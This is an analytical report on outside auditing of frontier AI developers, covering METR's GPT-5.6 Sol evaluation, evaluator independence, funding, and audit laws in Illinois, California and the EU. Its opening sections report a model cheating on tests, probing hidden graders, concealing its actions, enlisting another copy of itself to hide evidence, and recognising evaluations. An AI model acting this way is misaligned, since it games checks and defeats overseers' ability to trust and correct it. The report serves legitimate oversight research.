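GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by which METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. On one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating runs.

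| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three ways of treating runs in which the model cheated is clearly right. Marking them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Marking them as passes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another competent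 evaluator could have got different numbers from the same model.

METR therefore declined to treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, could not fully automate AI research, and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was reasonable, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers, which an outside test is supposed to avoid. The trend is also least useful for identifying a model that departs from it.

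OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information. METR said it had changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The difficulty has continued since GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's tests of public models and concluded that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

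### When a model recognises a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

Transluce studied a related effect in August 2026 by giving models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason at greater length and more critically. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer visibly does.

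Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model can recognise the test. As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor initially sees a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a harmless model always passes. If a dangerous model would fail nine times in ten, a pass lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If a dangerous model usually recognises the test and so fails only three times in ten, a pass lowers it only to about 15 percent. The auditor also usually doesn't know which of these failure rates is closer to the truth.

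OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing what it had done, and had told METR. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found some reassurance in this overt misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That is some evidence, but a monitor that catches clumsy deception may miss more careful attempts.

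METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. This makes sense, but it is awkward for auditors, because a clean record can then count against a model. METR thinks a conventional pre-release test can't settle this and that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, and an auditor needs both these samples and evidence that can reveal new problems in advance. Only the developer has records of how its unreleased models behave in everyday work, which is another good reason to embed evaluators there.

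### What can auditors check against?

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published accounting rules, so two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions. Without shared criteria, the conclusion depends on the auditor's own judgement, and a developer can look for a lenient auditor. METR had only its own convention for scoring a run in which the model cheated, and a different convention would have made the result more than twenty times higher.

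The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, which include limits on the developer's control and disclosure of conflicts of interest. It covers how evaluators work, but does not define how dangerous a model has to be to fail.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. AVERI is a think tank that launched with a team of seven. It plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a major auditor. Its staff helped write AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*. The "gold standard" he wants would cover practical questions, such as when a company should show auditors how it trains its models and whether auditors should work on company laptops.

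AVERI is also developing tools for auditors, including BenchRisk, a method for scoring the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and vouch for their quality without publishing them, which would partly get around the problem of redactions.

Auditors also need oversight. After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Brundage proposes a similar body for AI that could pay more than a government agency and could impose fines or withdraw accreditation. Without quality control, a rush of demand could lead firms to produce many poor audits as they try to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit.

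Detailed criteria will be hard to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that experts agree on little about the key risks or how they might arise. It is also hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. In *Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, which still fairly describes assurance of frontier systems.

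### The dispute over METR's independence

METR does more of this work than any other non-profit, so its independence is especially important. In September 2026 Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, citing social ties as the most serious reason. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

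Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had left the company to work at METR.

Gyges also objects that METR is far too small to monitor a company with thousands of employees, and that only a tiny fraction of METR's staff directly evaluate models. That fraction is probably larger than Gyges thinks, since METR lists 25 people as technical staff. Financial auditors also have far fewer people than their clients, and they manage by sampling. But six people can sample only a limited part of Anthropic and could easily miss something.

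Another objection is financial. Gyges points out that the free tokens AI companies give METR to use their models are worth a lot of money. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

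Finally, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR can't fix this, because only a contract or a law could.

METR partly addresses the criticism by refusing company money and donations from frontier company employees. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns some income from a small contract with the European AI Office. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. But METR uses the free tokens it gets from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that cut them off would disrupt much more than one assessment.

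METR's conduct is stronger evidence of its independence than its rules are. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and in November it showed that Anthropic's public wording on its own speed-up had left out something important. A reviewer trying to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to have published either finding. Still, METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion every time. If friendship affects METR's judgement, the effect would probably show up in close calls about whether a weak argument is good enough.

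The field has always been small, and people who have worked at frontier labs are the best qualified to evaluate their models. This is the usual reply to the social objection, and it explains the ties but doesn't make them harmless. Medicine has the same problem and has found ways to manage it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with a relevant commercial tie join a discussion but not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. An AI auditor could do much the same by letting former lab staff run tests while others sign the conclusion.

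AEF-1 is weaker on conflicts of interest. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluators "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, which misses anyone who recently left the company or hopes to join it soon. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous four years. Bak-Coleman found that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's research speed in the autumn had discussed a job with Anthropic, and that METR could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist question. The evidence appears to come from METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have been more open than the checklist required. But disclosure was a weak remedy, and the evaluator should have stepped aside.

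Embedding could make the social problem worse. Chiodo worries that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but METR has few people to rotate. A small organisation also struggles to exclude its most experienced people from an assessment, so the shortage of auditors makes it harder to keep them independent.

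Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest, and METR should do so. The review would be a small expense given how much trust METR is asking for, and it would shift the debate away from personal connections. Evaluators can also be more independent if they can survive losing access to developers. Buck writes that Redwood Research doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and that being shut out would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence.

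### Who should pay?

Apollo Research asks developers for a fair market fee. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company. These rules still leave Apollo with a financial interest in being hired again.

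Transluce may also charge developers, but it had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* also lets it take donations from developers' employees. In 2025 it got 32 percent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees. The donations came without restrictions, and Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures. But it is now assessing Anthropic's main rival, and its findings could affect the value of shares that employees of both companies may own. METR's ban on such donations is the better rule, if an evaluator can afford it.

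A rival's investment can create the same kind of conflict. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

Governments could pay auditors instead of AI companies doing so. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to fund a market for outside assessment through grants and competitions, and to consider building up their own testing capacity. Public money would free auditors from depending on the companies' fees, but it would leave them exposed to budget cuts and to pressure from governments that want their national AI industry to look good.

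Developers could also pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the auditors and pay them from it. None of the evaluators discussed here works this way.

| Who pays | Conflict removed | Conflict left |
|---|---|---|
| The audited developer | Dependence on donors who may hold stakes in AI companies | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Government | Dependence on developers for income | Politics and national interest |
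| All developers, through a pool | The audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor | Auditors still depend on the industry as a whole |
| Philanthropy | The developer can't reward a lenient auditor with fees | Donors may own shares in the developer or a rival |

None of the four funding models gives an auditor a right of access, so even a well-funded charity may go easy on a company to keep its access. Philanthropy has worked reasonably well for a handful of evaluators, but it depends on donors staying interested for as long as developers keep training models. A pooled fund looks best for regular audits of the whole industry, provided developers don't control the body that picks the auditors. If contributions were voluntary, though, developers with a lot to hide would have little reason to pay.

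## What does the Illinois audit law require?

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which made Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, the largest developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year and publish its report with redactions. They will also have to show the auditor their confidential safety documents, a right of access that no funding model provides. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed the Act and its own safety framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the developer's models are safe.

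### Who needs an audit, and when

The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers. A company is a frontier developer under the Act if it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers don't need an audit, but they must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

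Audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Only the audits and the published framework start in 2028, although *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) gave that year as the date the whole law takes effect. The other duties begin on January 1, 2027. From that day, a large developer can't build or run a frontier model in Illinois without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying its share of the state's costs. It must also send the state's emergency management agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

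The Act covers only catastrophic risks. A risk qualifies if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

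Many alarming events would not meet that threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's similar law did not cover the summer's hack by OpenAI's systems. In Illinois, a developer whose model attacked another company without injuring anyone or doing enormous damage would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls.

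### Who may carry out the audit

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and Illinois won't license auditors or approve the choice. The Act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that has hired such specialists could qualify, and a non-profit like METR probably could too.

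Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so some current evaluators can't be sure they qualify. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic, but it could audit OpenAI. It is less clear whether a financial interest would include free use of a developer's models, donations from its employees, or a consulting contract like the one Arthur Andersen had with Enron. The Act requires the audit report to disclose individual auditors' conflicts of interest, but doesn't expressly require those auditors to step aside.

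A developer can also replace its auditor. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, learned that its auditor, Osier, was about to report a serious breach. Larkfield could dismiss Osier before receiving the report and hire another auditor. It would still need a completed audit, and the new auditor might well find the same breach, but the Act would not require Larkfield to disclose the change.

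### What the auditor can see

The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This is better access than under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, in which Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. However, the developer may impose security rules: it can require the auditor to sign confidentiality terms and read documents on the developer's premises, and it can restrict note-taking.

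The Act mentions materials, but not interviews or the use of models. An auditor would struggle to assess a company's internal controls without talking to staff, so developers will probably have to allow some interviews. But an auditor could complete the audit without using a model. For example, if a developer's framework commits it to testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the auditor does not need to rerun the test to check that the developer ran it. The Act also has no procedure for settling disputes over which materials are necessary.

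Employees may not feel free to talk to the auditor either. The Act forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it doesn't cover reports to outside auditors. A separate change to the state's Whistleblower Act protects employees who disclose a violation in good faith, and doesn't limit whom they may tell. An employee could probably rely on this when telling an auditor that the company had broken its framework, but not when warning that the framework was too weak. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees may want protection for that warning just as much.

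### What the auditor certifies

The auditor's main finding is whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, reports on new models, internal use and misleading statements. Legislators didn't define substantial compliance. The report also has to:

- describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend improvements
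- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest
- explain the methods and the kind of information they reviewed

The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The audit doesn't cover the rules on reporting incidents to the state or protecting whistleblowers, because those are in other sections of the law.

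Section 10 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the developer writes many of the criteria for its own audit. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures model weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. But the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them.

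Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside red-teaming before every release but once allows only three. The auditor may have to report a material deviation, and the state could seek a fine. A second developer promises only that a senior manager will consider the test results before each release. If the manager considers worrying results and releases the model anyway, the second developer passes the audit, although the first was probably more careful.

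Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill and made the same point to Dougherty: a company could do everything in its framework, and have an auditor confirm it, while its model was still too risky to release. Wisor called the law a huge step forward but wants outsiders to judge how risky models are and whether they are ready for release.

The Act limits how far a developer can exploit this. The developer must publish its framework, so outsiders can see how weak the promises are, and it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But a company that expects an audit also has a reason to promise less, and an auditor can hardly find a breach if the framework says only that the company "may consider" doing something.

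One rule in Section 10 bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. To check this properly, an auditor would have to compare public statements with private evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's public figure for its own speed-up. A less ambitious auditor could confirm only that the company has a process for reviewing its statements. The Act doesn't specify how deep the check should go, so that will depend a lot on who does the first few audits.

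### Publication and redaction

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

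A developer can't suppress the report altogether, as Anthropic could have done with METR's reviews until October 2026. But the Act gives the auditor no right to publish anything itself or to warn readers, as METR did in November, that the redactions matter. A summary that hid a bad finding might break the rule against misleading statements, but the rule could be enforced only if someone noticed the omission.

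State officials aren't well placed to notice, because even on request they are entitled only to a redacted report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could perhaps obtain it in a lawsuit. The public can't use the state's freedom of information law to see any unredacted report or auditor's notes that officials obtain.

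### A first audit, from start to finish

A hypothetical developer called Fenwick trains its first model above 10^26 operations in 2027 and has $600 million in revenue that year. Fenwick first qualifies as a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, when 2027 becomes the preceding calendar year. It needs a published framework that day, because the 90-day delay applies only to the audit duty, which begins on March 31, 2028.

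The Act requires Fenwick to "annually retain" an auditor from that date, which could mean signing a contract on March 31 or at any time in the following twelve months. It sets no deadline for the audit itself. The only fixed limit is the 30 days Fenwick has for publication after it receives the report.

The table shows a quick audit and a slow one. The quick audit takes ten weeks, as long as the slowest of METR's early reviews. In the slow one, Fenwick signs at the last moment and the auditor takes a year.

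| Step | Quick audit | Slow audit |
|---|---|---|
| Audit duty begins | March 31, 2028 | March 31, 2028 |
| Fenwick signs a contract with an auditor | March 31, 2028 | March 30, 2029 |
| Auditor delivers the report | June 9, 2028 | March 30, 2030 |
| Last day to publish | July 9, 2028 | April 29, 2030 |

The slow version relies on a strained reading of the Act. The attorney general could argue that an annual audit implies an annual report, and a court would probably be sympathetic. Still, Fenwick could wait until April 29, 2030 to publish anything without missing a deadline in the Act. In the quick version, an auditor who started on March 31 would have only three months of compliance with the new framework to examine.

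### What a violation costs

A developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it fails to publish a required document, report a serious incident or comply with its own framework, or if it makes a misleading statement. Only the attorney general can sue. Failing to file the yearly ownership statement costs $1,000 a day.

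These are small sums for the companies concerned. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or roughly 18 hours' worth. The $3 million maximum is about 0.6 percent, or a little over two days' worth. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the two sums are 0.01 and 0.03 percent.

The first penalty may also be no more than the cost of a thorough audit, which Brundage and colleagues guessed would be $1 million or more at AAL-2. A company that cared only about money might therefore skip its first audit. The total could be higher than these limits suggest, because a developer that skipped an audit might break several rules at once and the Act doesn't explain how to count violations. But the fines alone give a large company little reason to comply, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit is probably the bigger deterrent.

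### How the bill changed

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, had introduced an earlier bill of the same name, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), in February 2026. In May she replaced the whole text of SB 315, which Senator Don Harmon had filed in January 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which she filed on May 11, contains the first version of the audit requirement.

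That version had audits starting in 2027 and required only that auditors follow best practices. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, correctly complained in committee on May 13 that nothing in it would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor." On May 19, Edly-Allen filed a second amendment, also published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which contained most of the audit rules now in the Act. The committee backed it 13–0 the next day, with Curran voting in favor, according to the vote record in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026). Curran later became a co-sponsor.

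| Provision | Version of May 11 | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | No requirement | Demonstrated competence, including experience with frontier safety experts |
| Financial ties | No rule | No financial interest either way, and no pay that depends on results |
| Faults to report | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations |
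| Publication deadline | None | 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| State's copy on request | Redactions only where federal law requires them | Same grounds for redaction as the public copy |
| Federal rules that can replace the Act's | Need not require audits | Must require equivalent or stricter audits |

The amendments made auditors more credible but let developers withhold more from the state. The new rules on competence and money answered Curran's complaint. The wider redactions are harder to justify, because the state could have kept a full copy confidential and officials now have no routine way to check whether a developer has removed too much. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the amendments drew on requests from the emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but doesn't specify who asked for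 which change.

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. All five opponents were Republicans. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows four Senate amendments and none in the House, so Pritzker signed the same operative text that the Senate passed. The House vote came only 16 days after the first draft of the audit duty.

#### Who supported it

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, who welcomed it as "enforceable accountability" and hoped that other states and the federal government would build on it. OpenAI preferred a federal law but told senators in April that it was open to a coordinated approach by the states, which could set a national direction. Neither company risked much, because the Act lets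 a developer write its own framework and choose its own auditor.

The trade group TechNet objected to the audits even after the second amendment. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This is partly right, since auditors without shared standards could reasonably disagree about what counts as substantial compliance. But checking whether a company has done what it promised is much less subjective than judging whether its model is safe, which the Act doesn't require auditors to do.

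The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers. This objection is weaker, because a startup with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need an audit unless its affiliates take it over that threshold. For a company just above the threshold, an AAL-1 audit would cost about 0.1 percent of revenue. The group's director, Jeremy Kudon, also complained that the audits broke with the plan for three states to follow the same framework, and that $500 million in revenue will become less unusual as the industry grows. He has a point about the threshold, since the Act doesn't adjust it.

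The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was satisfied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could perform the audits. He is probably right about basic compliance audits.

### Models below the threshold

The law's threshold of 10^26 operations may turn out to matter more than anything the lobbyists argued about. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures on the progress of the company's models (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). LessWrong user backslashN pointed out that most of Anthropic's frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations, and many considerably less (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish said something similar about most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier.

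The Act's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. For example, a model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train initially and another 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure includes these later stages, backslashN reports, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 appear to fall outside the Act's definition of a frontier model.

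A model might still qualify if Anthropic built it by training an older one further, because the Act counts the computing used for both. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would cross the threshold after an upgrade that took another 3 × 10^25. Vladimir Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably do build models this way. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's figures include all the training back to the first model.

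Anthropic will probably still need an audit, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Several of its models could exceed the threshold even if most don't. Nesov guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. Unreleased models also count, since the definition depends on training, not release.

But the Act only requires Anthropic to cover its frontier models in its framework and in the reports it must publish with each release. Anthropic could lawfully leave a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations out of both, however capable it was, and the auditor would then have nothing to check it against. If Anthropic chose to include such models in its framework, the auditor could probably hold it to that promise. Whether the audit covers some of the company's most widely used models may therefore depend on Anthropic's own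 choice, even though the company as a whole is under a legal duty.

A developer that kept every model below the computing threshold would avoid the audit, whatever its revenue. This will get easier as training becomes more efficient. Nesov estimates that recent advances let Anthropic get about three times as much from the same computing power. If so, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations to train would now need about 10^26, and after one more modest improvement the Act would no longer cover an equally capable model.

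The emergency management agency can't change the threshold. It can recommend updates to the Act in a yearly report, first due by January 1, 2029, but the General Assembly would have to pass them.

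## Which other laws and bills call for audits?

As of early December 2026, Illinois was the only US state to require frontier developers to undergo audits. Three earlier bills in California and New York included yearly audits, but none of those clauses became law. Both states now require developers to disclose their safety practices, and California has also begun to regulate auditors. Under the European Union's voluntary code, developers bring in outside evaluators for some models. A federal bill and a new California bill would go further than the Illinois law, but neither has passed.

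### The audit clauses that failed

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote the earliest of the three bills, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 to check their compliance with the bill's safety rules. Legislators passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he argued that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. This objection concerns which models the bill covered and would apply equally to a bill without audits.

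Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That summer's version also required yearly audits, but only starting in 2030. Wiener dropped them in September, shortly before the final votes, and Newsom signed the rest. Technology companies had long opposed compulsory audits as a burden, and Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so Wiener probably had to give up the audits to get a law.

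New York's RAISE Act, as Assemblymember Alex Bores first proposed it in March 2025, also called for a yearly independent audit, but the clause was dropped in negotiations. Restoring it would have been hard, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it close to SB 53, which by then had no audit clause.

Both states kept disclosure requirements. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its published framework how it uses outside assessors, and must state in its report on a new model how far outsiders took part. A developer that used hardly any outside assessors could probably comply by saying so.

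In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that because companies have much of the relevant expertise, SB 53 leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The law has no audit clause, so this verification is fairly limited. Singer and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

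*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute. It is a weaker argument against compliance audits, which check whether a developer is keeping its own current promises, so the criteria change whenever the developer revises those promises.

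### California's two laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills about auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit, so California has not caught up with Illinois, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that it has.

SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to assess AI developers or systems. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must take steps by January 1, 2028 to select and regulate IVOs, which must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the methods for doing so. The agency must also hold working groups on standards and report their findings to the Legislature. Each IVO will submit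 a yearly report, starting at least a year after the agency designates it.

The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls this a voluntary framework. Amendments on August 24 made clear that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of building or running an AI system. BSA, a software trade group that opposed both bills, welcomed the new wording.

The same amendments removed a proposed state commission that would have developed safety standards. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have let an auditor assess a model against an "advanced safety standard" as well as state law. Removing this was a loss, because auditors need something to check besides a developer's own promises.

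An earlier version of the bill, from March 2025, also gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another early version only required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could try to rebut that presumption.

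Offering immunity was risky because a lenient certifier could have spared a developer from paying large damages. But it would have given developers a reason to seek outside review. The final law doesn't reward developers for hiring an IVO or penalise them for not hiring one.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency has to set up a public registry of them by January 1, 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". According to Xinhua, a covered AI audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

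The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the main duties of a registered auditor:

- It must give the client a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law.
- It may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
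- It may not stop its own employees from blowing the whistle or punish them for it.

The public can report misconduct through the registry. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor, and refer a case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

Earlier versions of the rule on jobs were stricter. They barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final rule would cover a case like that of the METR team member who discussed a job with Anthropic, if the talks happened during a covered audit. It wouldn't stop an auditor from accepting an offer the day after signing the report, although the general rule on impaired independence might prohibit an arrangement made in advance.

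Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could ignore both laws. It wouldn't have to hire an IVO, and it could keep commissioning Osier to review its risk reports. Osier would probably have to register only if it checked Larkfield's compliance with California law, such as SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. Most of METR's work so far has been about risk, not legal compliance, so it might well fall outside the registry. Because frontier developers would have no duty to be audited, AB 1405's main effect on them could be to make voluntary audits of legal compliance slightly harder to arrange.

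The two laws make more sense as preparation for an audit requirement. If California later adopts one, it will already have a list of auditors and perhaps some agreed methods, neither of which Illinois has. California's conflict-of-interest rules for auditors also cover more than the financial ties that Illinois bans. OpenAI supported both bills. BSA objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies facing a patchwork of rules. That risk is real, but somebody has to start, and a registry is fairly easy to change later.

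Virginia is at an earlier stage. In 2026 its legislators passed HB 797, which directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The bill places no duty on developers or auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that favours such audits, says it expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

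### When the EU's code requires an outside evaluator

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models but lets them do the evaluations themselves. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter commits to more than the Act requires, including using independent external evaluators.

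Signatories have to assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the European market. They must test the model themselves and, unless one of two exceptions applies, also have qualified outsiders evaluate it.

The first exception covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The company has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests and has no differences that could be expected to increase the risk. A developer's most capable new model will rarely qualify. The exception applies to each risk separately, so a model might need an outside evaluation for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

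The other exception is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. It has to start looking early, and the Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a proper search. If the search fails, the company may evaluate the model without an outside evaluator, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

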